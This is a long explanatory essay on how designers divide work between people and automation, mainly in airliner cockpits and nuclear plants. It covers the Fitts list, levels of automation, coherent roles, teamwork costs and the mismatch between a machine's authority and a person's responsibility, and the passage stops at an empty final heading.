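# Function allocation between humans and automation, and how to keep people's roles coherent

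## What function allocation is and why people end up with the leftovers

Function allocation is the design decision about which parts of a job people do and which machines do. Somebody makes this decision, deliberately or not, whenever a machine takes over some of the work in a cockpit, a factory or a nuclear plant's control room. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have argued since 1951 about how designers should make it.

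An airliner about to descend towards an airport on autopilot has to follow a published arrival route, which lists the waypoints it must cross, some with altitude or speed restrictions. The flight management system, a computer, plans a path through those waypoints and turns it into targets for heading, altitude and speed. To meet the targets, the autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle adjusts the engines. The pilot can type waypoints and restrictions into the flight management system using the control display unit (CDU), a screen with a keyboard. The pilot can also use the mode control panel (MCP) to dial in a target heading, altitude or speed directly and choose how the autopilot should pursue it.

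The crew can leave the whole path of this descent to the flight management system, manage the altitudes themselves on the MCP and leave the lateral route to the system, or set every target by hand. Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010, lists the tasks that stay with the pilot even with the most automation now in use. The pilot talks to the controllers, enters each newly cleared altitude on the MCP, runs the checklists, and extends the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes, which no machine on board can do. The pilot also watches the automation, although nobody has explicitly assigned that job.

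An unexpected tailwind is enough to make the pilot intervene. The aircraft drifts above its planned path, the automation lowers the nose to recapture it, and the speed rises. At ten knots above the planned speed, a message appears calling for more drag, and the pilot has to deploy the speed brakes. If the aircraft still strays more than 400 feet from the path, the automation stops following it and holds the speed instead, regardless of any altitude restrictions the controllers have imposed. The pilot then has to inform the controllers.

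### The basic terms

A function is a piece of work that the goals of a job require, such as controlling airspeed. An agent is any person or machine that carries out functions. The engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett use "authority" to mean being assigned to carry out a function. In everyday English the word suggests the power to overrule somebody, but the formal ability to stop, correct or replace what another agent does is better called override power. Responsibility means being accountable for the outcome to an organisation, a regulator or the law. During the descent, the autothrottle may have authority over airspeed while the crew remain responsible for it. This split can put the crew in what David Woods in 1985 called a double bind.

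Other writers use these words differently. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) reports that American nuclear guidance defines function allocation as assigning "responsibility" for functions to personnel, automation or both. Feigh and Pritchett would call most of that authority. The difference matters because a machine can carry out a function but cannot be held accountable for it in court.

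Taskwork is the work a job requires no matter how people and machines divide it. Teamwork is the extra work that dividing it creates, such as instructing another agent or checking what it does.

Johnson illustrates the difference with airspeed. A pilot flying by hand has one action, controlling the airspeed, which they repeat every two seconds or so. When the autopilot takes over that function, it controls the airspeed fifty times a second in Johnson's sketch, and the pilot gains a new action, updating the target speed once a minute or whenever an air traffic controller issues a new instruction. Both the pilot and the autopilot now have to keep track of the target speed, which, unlike the airspeed itself, exists in this sense only because one agent needs to instruct another.

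The timings only illustrate a notation (the hand-flying pilot takes an implausible hundredth of a second for each correction), so they cannot show whether the pilot now has more or less to do. Whatever the timings, the kind of work has changed from taskwork (controlling airspeed) to teamwork (entering a target and checking that the autopilot is holding it). A designer who counts only the function that moved to the autopilot will miss the work of entering and checking.

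### From the Fitts list to levels of automation

The first systematic attempt to divide tasks between people and machines came in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. It compares people with the machines of the day in eleven short statements, which are still known as the Fitts list.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
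|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
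| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list by writing that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of skills as further considerations. Someone who followed the list literally would just assign each function according to the column it falls under. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling that exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading".

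Critics have raised two main objections to the list. Nehemiah Jordan put forward the first, a paradox, in 1963. If an engineer can describe what a person does in terms that allow comparison with a machine, the engineer can probably build the machine, so the person's column keeps shrinking. Sidney Dekker and David Woods pressed the second in 2002, arguing that the list encourages a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The airspeed example is a small counterexample, since the substitution created a new action for the pilot.

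De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a scientific theory for explaining allocation decisions that designers have already made. They argue that it does this well because it is simple and general, and captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They also complain, reasonably, that critics who prefer to talk about cooperation between people and machines give no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. Still, a rule can correctly predict what designers will automate without showing whether the remaining functions make a workable job for anyone, which is the question a designer has to answer.

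Practitioners kept using the list. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most current methods compare human and machine capabilities first and treat cost, regulation and workers' health and safety as secondary factors.

The list of tasks that machines do well has meanwhile grown. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou could still argue that people's part in highly automated systems was to perceive patterns, reason inductively and improvise. In a 2025 review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission observe that some machines now match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human. They suggest that comparing who is better at a task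 "may no longer have a role" in future allocation decisions. If a person and a machine could both do a task well, the comparison doesn't settle which of them should do it, and the choice has to depend on context.

They make the suggestion in their introduction as a reason for doing the review, not as a finding from the 123 works they selected. To keep the screening manageable, they set aside any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, which seems to have excluded searches on "function allocation" itself. They then checked reference lists to find works they had missed.

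In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed replacing the two columns with a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to implement. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At the top level, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a designer can choose a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For example, a system might gather and sort data with no human help but leave the decision to a person.

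Researchers now commonly describe function allocation in terms of levels of automation, and 112 of the works that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed discuss them. Levels improve on an all-or-nothing choice, but each level describes only how a person and a machine share one function or one stage of it. A designer could pick a sensible level for every function in a cockpit without ever considering what kind of job the pilot's parts of those functions make together.

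### Comparison, leftovers and Bainbridge's irony

The human factors engineer Robert Bailey named two ways of allocating functions. In comparison allocation, the designer compares people and machines on each function and gives it to whichever does it better. The Fitts list belongs to this approach. In leftover allocation, the designer automates whatever seems technically possible within the budget, without comparing the two, and leaves the rest to people.

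Allocation by comparison gives people some functions because they are good at them, while leftover allocation gives them whatever nobody has managed to automate. The two methods produce more similar results as machines improve, because once machines do better in most comparisons, the functions that remain with people are increasingly the ones nobody has managed to automate. Both methods also allocate one function at a time, so neither includes a step at which somebody looks at the human's share as a whole.

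In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who mainly studied process plants such as chemical works and power stations, wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. But they still leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate. The operator can end up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers often give little thought to supporting those tasks. She mentions an arrangement in which normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. The operator of such a plant does the unusual parts of the job without the routine work that used to connect them.

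Running a process routinely builds the skill and knowledge that people need for the tasks automation leaves them. Bainbridge sorts these leftovers into monitoring the automatic system and taking over (or calling somebody more experienced) when it goes wrong. She notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has had no such preparation and may be out of practice, and something has probably already gone wrong. So automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point about supervisors, who cannot be unskilled, since they would not know what to look for.

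Bainbridge's paper is an argument of a few pages, based on earlier studies of process operators and sustained attention. It contains no experiment comparing an arbitrary collection of tasks with a well-chosen one. The concern was also not entirely new. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 report had already advised "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and had warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill. Researchers in the field kept using the report's list but largely forgot these warnings.

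The cockpit fits Bainbridge's description fairly well. Johnson writes that designers of modern aircraft assign almost every function they can to automation in normal conditions, and that the humans "pick up" what remains, scattered across the work. The pilot in the descent types a controller's instruction into the CDU, runs a checklist, extends the speed brakes on request and monitors the path. Some of these tasks are given to the pilot for good reason. Entering each cleared altitude, for instance, is a deliberate safeguard against descending too low. The pilot does others because the machine cannot take a spoken instruction or move the flaps, so they are assigned according to the limits of the equipment rather than what would make a sensible job.

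Feigh and Pritchett, who both worked on the Georgia Tech project, developed its ideas in three companion papers published in March 2014. *Requirements for effective function allocation* sets out five requirements for dividing work between people and machines, and urges designers to settle the division before they create the technology and interfaces. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* covers how to model such a division, and *Measuring human-automation function allocation* derives metrics from the model and applies them to simulations of an airliner's flight deck during descent.

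## Five requirements for a workable division of work

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements for any division of work, however the designer arrived at it. They do not try to identify the best division. They collected problems that researchers had reported with existing allocations, traced each problem to its origin, and argued from there for a requirement that would address it. First, each agent must be able to perform each function it is given. Second, it must be able to perform all of its functions together. Third, the teamwork that the division creates must be reasonable. Fourth, the division must suit the way the work unfolds over time. Fifth, someone should make the division deliberately, early in design.

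Feigh and Pritchett's paper combines a literature review with an argument from first principles and presents no new data. They do not describe how they searched the literature, whereas Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 titles to arrive at their 123 works. Relying on reported problems also biases the review, because researchers have little reason to write about an allocation that leaves people with leftover tasks but still works well. The review can therefore establish that certain failures happen and explain them plausibly, but not how common they are or whether a division of work that meets all five requirements would avoid them.

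### Each function on its own

Designers who compare people with machines, function by function, already check that each can do its assigned work, but Feigh and Pritchett complain that they mostly check the machine. A level of automation, for instance, describes what the machine can do without specifying what the person ends up doing. Pilots may constantly override a highly automated system and so end up doing the job themselves. A system that only issues alerts has a low level of automation, but if procedures require the pilot to obey every alert, the system in effect controls the pilot's actions, and the pilot becomes an "unthinking servo-actuator", a motor that moves a part on command.

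Every automatic system also has boundary conditions, the limits within which its designers meant it to work. Designers most readily automate what they can specify clearly, such as normal operation or an established emergency shutdown. Outside its boundary conditions, the automation may fail in unexpected ways or offer little help, generally when the person needs help most. Feigh and Pritchett call such automation brittle. They note that many autoflight systems are not rated to control an aircraft in an unusual attitude, or when ice may have formed on vital sensors.

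Someone then has to notice when the machine reaches its limits, and leftover allocation gives that job to the person. Feigh and Pritchett cite experiments from the 1990s in which people proved poor at monitoring automation, and note that Fitts had suggested the reverse, that "machines should monitor men". If monitoring is a function, leftover allocation fails even this simplest test, because it gives people a job they are known to do badly. Designers can miss this because monitoring seldom appears on the list of functions. They also tend to ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in expected conditions, whereas with a human colleague they would also ask who will be accountable for the result.

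### The whole set at once

An agent that can do each of its functions may still be unable to do them all in the time available. Constant overload is easy to spot, and organisations usually fix it quickly, but short spikes in workload are harder to predict. Feigh and Pritchett compare the problem to staffing a fire station, which needs a crew large enough for emergencies.

Automation generally lowers people's average workload, and the aviation industry used that reduction to cut flight crews from three or more to two. But automation can also raise peak workload. When a controller reroutes a highly automated aircraft, the crew suddenly have a lot of programming to do while answering the controller and perhaps finding charts for the new route. Between such moments, they may have so little to do that they get bored and lose track of what the aircraft is doing. Average workload hides both problems,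 because a pilot who has nothing to do for fifty minutes and twice too much to do for the next ten still has a low average for the hour.

Counting actions can also mislead a designer because much of the work that automation leaves to people is thinking. They have to gather information, judge it, and sometimes reconstruct how the machine reached its output. Pilots' reports about emergency alerts and decision aids suggest that pilots can feel forced to rely on the machine's decision because they have no time to work through the problem themselves.

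The effort this thinking takes depends on which functions a person does together, so it can't be calculated by adding up the functions separately. If two functions depend on the same information, a person who already does one can take on the other with fairly little extra effort. A function that needs its own readings and background knowledge can take far more effort than its size on a task list would suggest. Because the combination matters, Feigh and Pritchett arrive at the idea of a coherent role.

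### Coherent roles

They describe coherence both from the bottom up and from the top down. From the bottom up, the functions in a coherent role share information and knowledge and build on one another, and the division between agents prevents conflicts over low-level actions and resources. From the top down, the functions together serve goals of the work in a way the person can recognise, and the person can deliberately coordinate them and adapt them when circumstances change.

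The airliner's descent shows how tasks can each be acceptable on their own but fail together as a role. Any qualified pilot can do every task that remains when the flight management system controls the path. When the message calling for more drag appears, the pilot can easily move the speed brake lever, but judging whether the brakes will be enough, or whether the aircraft is about to stray so far that the automation stops following the path, requires knowing the wind, the planned path and the distance left to run. Entering altitudes and reading checklists do not keep the pilot aware of these. A conscientious pilot will track them anyway, as extra work that nobody assigned. A pilot who does not will have to work them out after the message appears, when the speed is already too high.

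The pilot's tasks also don't form a coherent role when viewed from the top down. The goal is to arrive at the right height and speed, but the pilot controls only the drag, while the automation controls the path and pitch. A pilot who saw trouble coming might want to slow down earlier or ask the controllers to relax an altitude restriction, but the assigned role is to add drag on request. The pilot can take back more of the job by switching to the mode control panel, but that means changing the allocation in the middle of the descent, when there is least time to do it.

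The pilot could instead manage the whole vertical side of the descent, setting altitudes, speeds and drag, while the system followed the lateral route. The pilot's functions would then draw on the same few quantities and serve one obvious goal. But the pilot would also have more to do, and the requirements don't specify how to weigh coherence against workload.

A designer needs both halves of the definition, because a role can meet one and not the other. Someone who only monitors altitude, speed and path and calls out deviations has closely connected information but no way to adapt anything. Someone whose job is to land the passengers safely, but who can only work the flaps, radio and checklists, has a clear goal and scattered information.

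There is little evidence for this part of the argument. Feigh and Pritchett write that a person given an incoherent set of leftover tasks can neither coordinate the search for information nor adapt the work to its goals. They cite *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (Dekker and Woods, 2002), a five-page conceptual essay. Bainbridge had not tested the idea either. The reasoning is persuasive, but their review cites no experiment comparing the results of giving people coherent and incoherent sets of tasks of equal size.

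### The work that dividing creates

Each way of dividing the same taskwork requires different teamwork, so a designer who compares two allocations is comparing two different sets of work. Feigh and Pritchett want designers to add the teamwork to each agent's list of tasks, then check again whether the agent can do each piece of coordination and whether it can handle all its work combined. The list also includes waiting, because an agent that finishes early may have to sit idle until the others complete their parallel tasks.

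People coordinate partly by noticing what others are doing. A first officer who sees the captain listening to a controller will usually hold a routine question until the call ends. The automation that Feigh and Pritchett described in 2014 mostly could not detect whether an interruption would be welcome, and it interrupted people at bad moments. Researchers call this clumsy automation. Automation should still interrupt sometimes, because a well-timed interruption can give people information they need and improve their decisions.

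Feigh and Pritchett find it useful to think of the machine as a team member, but they list the ways in which it is a poor one. It has no obligations and does not worry about consequences. A human colleague will generally try to make things work in unfamiliar circumstances, while automation cannot function properly outside its boundary conditions. One aid they mention is the "playbook" that Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed in 2007. Designers define a set of allocations in advance, and people call them up as needed. Pilots already do something similar when they choose an autopilot mode.

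Feigh and Pritchett give no figure for how much teamwork is reasonable. In practice, the designer has to count the coordination an allocation requires and judge whether it is reasonable before accepting the allocation.

### Work that unfolds over time

When a pilot flies by hand with the autothrottle on, the pilot controls pitch, the angle of the nose, and the autothrottle controls speed. Pitch and speed are coupled, so the pilot and the autothrottle keep disturbing each other's work even though each performs its own function well. When the pilot raises the nose, the aircraft slows and the autothrottle adds power. The extra power disturbs the pitch, the pilot corrects it, and the correction affects the speed again.

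A coherent division of work should prevent this kind of conflict over low-level actions, but a designer would not see the conflict in a list of which agent performs each function. Feigh and Pritchett conclude that designers often need to analyse how the work runs in time. They should look for places where one agent waits for another, where agents interrupt each other, and where tasks pile up.

They also want the division to follow established procedures where these exist, as in aviation, because procedures support people's memory and keep the work consistent. An allocation that doesn't follow a checklist loses some of these benefits.

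People choose how to do a job according to the time and information they think they have. Automation that forces them through a fixed sequence of actions removes that choice, and Feigh and Pritchett cite studies in which people responded with workarounds or stopped using the automation. But people also depend on regularity, because they can plan only for what they can predict. Work becomes less predictable when one agent's actions keep creating demands on another, or when the allocation changes while the work is going on.

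### Deciding early

When an organisation changes how it operates, the division of work is often a by-product of the technology, procedures and staff it already has. Feigh and Pritchett want designers to settle the division first because the machine's logic, the interfaces, the procedures and the training all depend on it. If a fault is found only once the equipment is complete enough for operators to try, correcting it may cost too much, and the organisation then compensates for it with procedures and training. Dearden describes the same problem in *Allocation of Function in early systems design*, a project sponsored by the defence company BAE Systems. In complex, highly automated systems, designers can spend many years and millions of pounds after making a decision before they can first evaluate it in a simulation or prototype.

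This advice is hard to reconcile with the requirement about dynamics. By Feigh and Pritchett's own account, many problems show up only in simulation or in real operations, and early in a project there is nothing to operate. They propose modelling the work itself, much as engineers model an aircraft's flight before building it. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, report that the workshop had already reached a similar conclusion, that designers should test allocations as early as possible, using computer simulation, quick prototypes or trials with people.

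Some projects have no early design stage in which to allocate functions. Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, observes that existing guidance is written for designs that start from scratch. An operating plant usually upgrades with a vendor's qualified digital system, which engineers can configure in only a limited number of ways, so the vendor has already decided much of the allocation. The plant's engineers could still use the five requirements to reject a product, but they would have little scope to design one around them.

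### Fuld's complaint about method

Robert Fuld argued in *The fiction of function allocation*, published in the first issue of *Ergonomics in Design* in 1993, that formal function allocation was a problematic and frustrating way to do practical design, although major textbooks still championed it. Hancock and Scallen summarise his case, which drew on his own experience, in *The Future of Function Allocation* (1996). The criticism did not surprise them. They were more concerned that nobody had replied, because the silence suggested that the profession agreed with him.

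According to Beevis and Essens, a NATO study group reviewed the human engineering techniques in use in different countries between 1988 and 1991 and judged those for function allocation the weakest. Most of these techniques only ranked people against machines, so analysts could seldom relate the results to the performance of the whole system. In 2022 Kovesdi still found few published cases of anyone applying a formal method to a real design. Fuld wrote in 2000 that function allocation was a useful theory but not a practical method.

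Hancock and Scallen proposed letting the allocation change during operations. They argued that designers never know enough about future situations to describe every task and assign it in advance. *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation* (Scallen and Hancock, 2001) distinguishes static allocation, in which designers assign tasks once and the assignment stays fixed during operations, from adaptive or dynamic allocation, in which control of a task shifts between person and machine during the work. A letter in *Triggering Dynamic Function Allocation* (1997) agreed that dynamic allocation was far superior for complex systems, but pointed out that Hancock and Scallen had not specified who should trigger the shift.

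Later researchers have largely agreed with them. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 works and report that all 111 that discuss how to keep people in the loop favour dynamic over static allocation, though they do not assess the strength of the evidence in each work. Most of the works also recommend letting the person control the switching, partly to avoid surprises. This concern about surprises lends some support to Feigh and Pritchett's warning that a shifting allocation is harder to predict.

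A designer who chooses dynamic allocation still has to decide which functions can move between the person and the automation, and who may move them. Every arrangement the system can switch into also has to leave the person with a workable role, so the designer has to check several allocations against the five requirements instead of one.

A debate at the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 1997 annual meeting addressed the more basic doubt, whether anyone can allocate functions rationally at all. According to *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998), Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that nobody ever could, while Woods and Hancock argued the opposite. Feigh and Pritchett do not take a side. They propose no method for choosing an allocation and leave aside whether the activity is science, engineering or a black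 art. The five requirements therefore let a designer recognise a bad allocation but provide no procedure for producing a good one, and to that extent Fuld's complaint stands.

### Dekker and Woods on substitution

Dekker and Woods think no better method is coming, because "who does what" is the wrong question. Against the substitution myth, they argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, often in ways designers do not anticipate. They want designers to ask how to make people and machines get along. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say this requires observability and directability. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it fluently when they see a need to.

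A hospital case shows what Dekker and Woods mean. *The ironies of human factors* takes it from a 1996 study in which Richard Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new equipment for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams needed an elaborate set-up before each procedure. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window to the screen. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it each time. Nobody had listed this work as a function when the equipment arrived.

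Feigh and Pritchett answer much of this criticism. They require designers to count teamwork because a machine never simply removes a function from a person's work, and the technicians' set-up routine is the sort of work they want counted. But they cannot ensure that a designer will foresee it. In *The ironies of human factors*, Erik Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as people imagine it from work as people do it, and hold that some gap between the two will always remain. People close the gap by adjusting what they do. A designer who applies the five requirements before the equipment exists is applying them to imagined work. Simulation can narrow the gap, but it will not reveal an interaction that nobody thought to put in the model.

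These criticisms do not oblige designers to give up allocating functions. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, replies that human factors is a discipline of analysis and design and needs language and methods focused on the work. De Winter and Dodou report his view that researchers who drop function allocation cannot expect to engage seriously with engineers. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* builds the criticism into a template for the models that systems engineers draw. When an engineer moves work from a person to a machine, the template also calls for the work of supervising the machine, so a model that simply replaces the person is visibly incomplete.

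Observability would help the pilot in the descent, who could see the aircraft drifting high before the message appeared, but the pilot's job would still be scattered. Feigh and Pritchett accept that a good interface can partly make up for incoherent roles, but they trace the problem to how the designer divided the work. Their argument holds up well here against Dekker and Woods, because someone still has to decide whether the pilot or the autothrottle controls the engines, and the goal of making them work well together does not settle that.

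### Who makes the decision

Rose Challenger, Chris Clegg and Craig Shepherd argued in 2013 that the field had framed function allocation too narrowly, as a series of decisions about single tasks. They treat it as central to the design of a whole work system, and therefore as a concern for the people who commission and pay for the system as well as those who design and use it. They want an explicit function allocation stage early in development, with end users taking part. Participants would use evidence, discuss the options in terms of risk and work through scenarios repeatedly.

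Much of this agrees with Feigh and Pritchett, who also call for an explicit early decision and expect designers to take account of economics, regulation and policy. The difference is in who takes part. Feigh and Pritchett address people who are designing a system, but some of the most important allocation decisions come before any design work. An airline that has resolved to fly with two pilots has already decided much of the division of work. An engineer who checks each pilot's whole set of functions might find that two pilots are not enough, but the finding matters only if someone with the power to hire a third takes it into account. Kovesdi sees a similar gap in American nuclear guidance, which focuses on what the individual operator perceives, thinks and does, and has little on how automation changes the crew or the organisation around it.

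The five requirements also mostly concern whether people can do the work that a division gives them and make sense of it. They do not require designers to consult end users, who are well placed to raise the question of whether anyone would want the job.

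## Accountable for what a machine does

People have good reason to be wary of a job in which they answer for what a machine does. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described an imaginary computer consultant like the expert systems that artificial intelligence researchers were building at the time. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for. The program offers a solution, sometimes with a justification, and the user either acts on it or overrides it.

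Woods complained that developers concentrated on building a machine that usually gave the right answer and left the user to connect it to the world. The user fetched data for it and filtered out its bad answers. The user was also responsible for the outcome and had the authority "in principle" to override the machine. In practice, the user could only accept or reject each answer, and Woods saw a danger that people would end up doing one or the other every time. Someone who always rejects the machine's answers may look for grounds to call it unreliable. Someone else may never override it because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious. In this double bind, both people remain responsible for the outcome even though neither is still judging the machine's answers.

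He quoted a 1984 description of chip design. An experienced engineer could lay out a whole circuit by hand or let a program do it. If the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to connect them without knowing why the program had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

Woods did not test any of this. He invented the consultant and left readers to judge how well it represented real ones. He cited earlier reports of the same double bind with decision aids that offered solutions and with control automation, including a 1976 evaluation of a steel mill. But he wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at filtering another decision maker's solutions.

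Feigh and Pritchett apply the double bind to machines that act as well as machines that advise, but they use "authority" differently from Woods. Woods means the power to overrule the machine, which the user formally has but can't use well, while Feigh and Pritchett mean the assignment to carry out the function, which now belongs to the machine. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, credit Woods with identifying the authority-responsibility mismatch but follow Feigh and Pritchett's usage, defining it as one agent carrying out a task while another is responsible for the outcome. Such mismatches are very common, and they become double binds only when the responsible person has no good way to step in.

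### From accountability to human error

During an airliner's descent, the autothrottle controls the speed, but the crew remain accountable for it. They can answer for the speed only if they know whether the autothrottle is controlling it properly, so they have to monitor the autothrottle.

Bhattacharyya's thesis *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (2016), which Pritchett supervised, explains why this work is demanding. Nobody knows when the machine will fail, so the person must monitor it continuously, at least at some level. The monitor needs the same information as the machine, or its equivalent. People are generally poor at passive monitoring, and deciding whether to intervene can be both difficult and urgent.

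To catch a problem early, the crew need to know the actual speed, the target speed, the mode the automation is in, and the wind and path ahead. If the displays do not show this, or events move too fast to interpret, the crew cannot oversee the autothrottle and can only trust it. Without a firm basis for that trust, they may trust it too much and leave a wrong speed uncorrected, or trust it too little and disconnect a system that was working. Feigh and Pritchett complain that people then treat either mistake as human error, although it began with the division of work. A pilot with a disconnect button could nearly always have acted differently, and according to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people looking for the cause of a failure tend to stop at the person or group closest to it who could have done so.

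Being accountable for a machine does not always require monitoring it constantly. The manager of an office building may be accountable for the lifts but does not watch them run, because inspectors check them periodically and engineers understand how they fail. Constant monitoring is necessary when a machine can meet conditions its designers did not plan for and nothing else will catch the failure in time. A person monitoring a machine may also need less information than the machine uses. They can check that a speed is within safe limits with one dial and knowledge of the limits, but checking that the machine has chosen the best speed could require all the information it used to choose.

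Woods suggested using signal detection theory to describe a person who filters a machine's output. The theory separates sensitivity from the response criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person requires before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the consequences of each possible outcome. Accountability changes those consequences, so it can move the criterion, but it does not supply the information and skill that sensitivity depends on. An airline that disciplined pilots for disconnecting a working autopilot would probably get fewer disconnections, including when the autopilot was wrong.

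A conscientious user might solve each problem independently and then compare the answer with the machine's. Woods thought this did not resolve the double bind. The user would also have to stay skilled at work the machine now does, which is the problem Bainbridge raised.

### The double standard

Feigh and Pritchett conclude that designers judge machines by a lower standard than they judge people, because designers tend to ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in expected conditions, and not who will answer for the result.

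The American rule for autopilots partly bears this out. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* rule, the system must not create hazardous loads or deviations in any flight condition "appropriate to its use". This applies during malfunctions as well as normal operation, so regulators don't judge these systems only when everything goes as expected. But they judge a malfunction on the assumption that the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time", so a system can meet the rule even if it relies on the pilot to correct its failures.

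Human pilots have a backup too, since airliners fly with two of them. But *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that each pilot is responsible for being fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. The pilot who is not controlling the flight path should be ready to intervene in both normal and abnormal situations. Autopilots are not expected to be able to take over from a struggling pilot in all conditions.

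A machine cannot be accountable for anything, so the whole human standard cannot apply to it. However, a designer can name the person or organisation that will answer for each function a machine performs, and check that they have the means to do so. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that analysts, besides allocating functions, identify decision points, where an agent has a choice of actions, and responsibility points, where agents identify the consequences of their decisions.

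### Three meanings of authority

Arguments about who has authority over a machine often go wrong because "authority" can mean being assigned a task, being able to override whatever is doing it, or having the time and knowledge to use that override. During the descent, the autothrottle is assigned to control the speed. The crew can override it by disconnecting it or pushing the thrust levers against it, and the autopilot rule requires manufacturers to make both possible. But the crew don't always have the time and knowledge to do so. For example, a pilot who has not noticed that the speed is wrong has no reason to press the disconnect button, even with a thumb already on it.

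American law gives responsibility for an aircraft and authority over it to the same person. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations to the extent needed to deal with the emergency, though the regulator can ask for a written report afterwards.

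The captain both answers for the flight and has final authority over it, so on paper there is no double bind. However, that authority is a form of override power. The captain may switch off the autopilot, or break a rule in an emergency, but being allowed to do so doesn't provide any information about what the flight management system is about to do, or any more time to think.

The FAA's guidance to airlines removes the mismatch by defining the pilot flying as always in control of the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off. It warns that policies dealing only with the use of automation can wrongly place responsibility on the system. This is sensible advice for a pilot who might otherwise stop paying attention, but it is a misleading description of the work. The autothrottle still adjusts the engines, and a pilot who is responsible for "being fully aware" of the flight path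 still needs a way to become aware of it.

A 2013 design rule comes closer to the third meaning. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to make controls and information usable in a way that suits the urgency of the crew's tasks. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene in a manner appropriate to the task. Regulators therefore recognise that a disconnect button is not enough. However, the rule sets no minimum time for intervening, and because it covers only equipment, it cannot ensure that a busy crew will have enough time to intervene.

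Sometimes no display could give the person enough time. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. A computer in the driver's car could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. For either to help, the computer has to recognise the danger and also recognise that the driver is not responding. A warning works only if the driver then acts on it. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

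P(prevented by warning) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver acts on warning)

P(prevented by braking) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises the danger 95% of the time and the driver's inaction 99% of the time, and that drivers act on 70% of warnings. The warning then prevents about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Braking can never prevent fewer accidents than the warning, because the warning works only if the driver also acts on it. But if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, braking does more harm than a warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind.

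Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the machine should sometimes take over without the human's approval, so whether the human should have final authority depends on the context. This is hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. They also doubt that it is wise to blame a person who had full authority but almost no time to use it. Their equations show which arrangement prevents more accidents, but not who should be held accountable when the machine brakes wrongly.

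### Delegating to people and to machines

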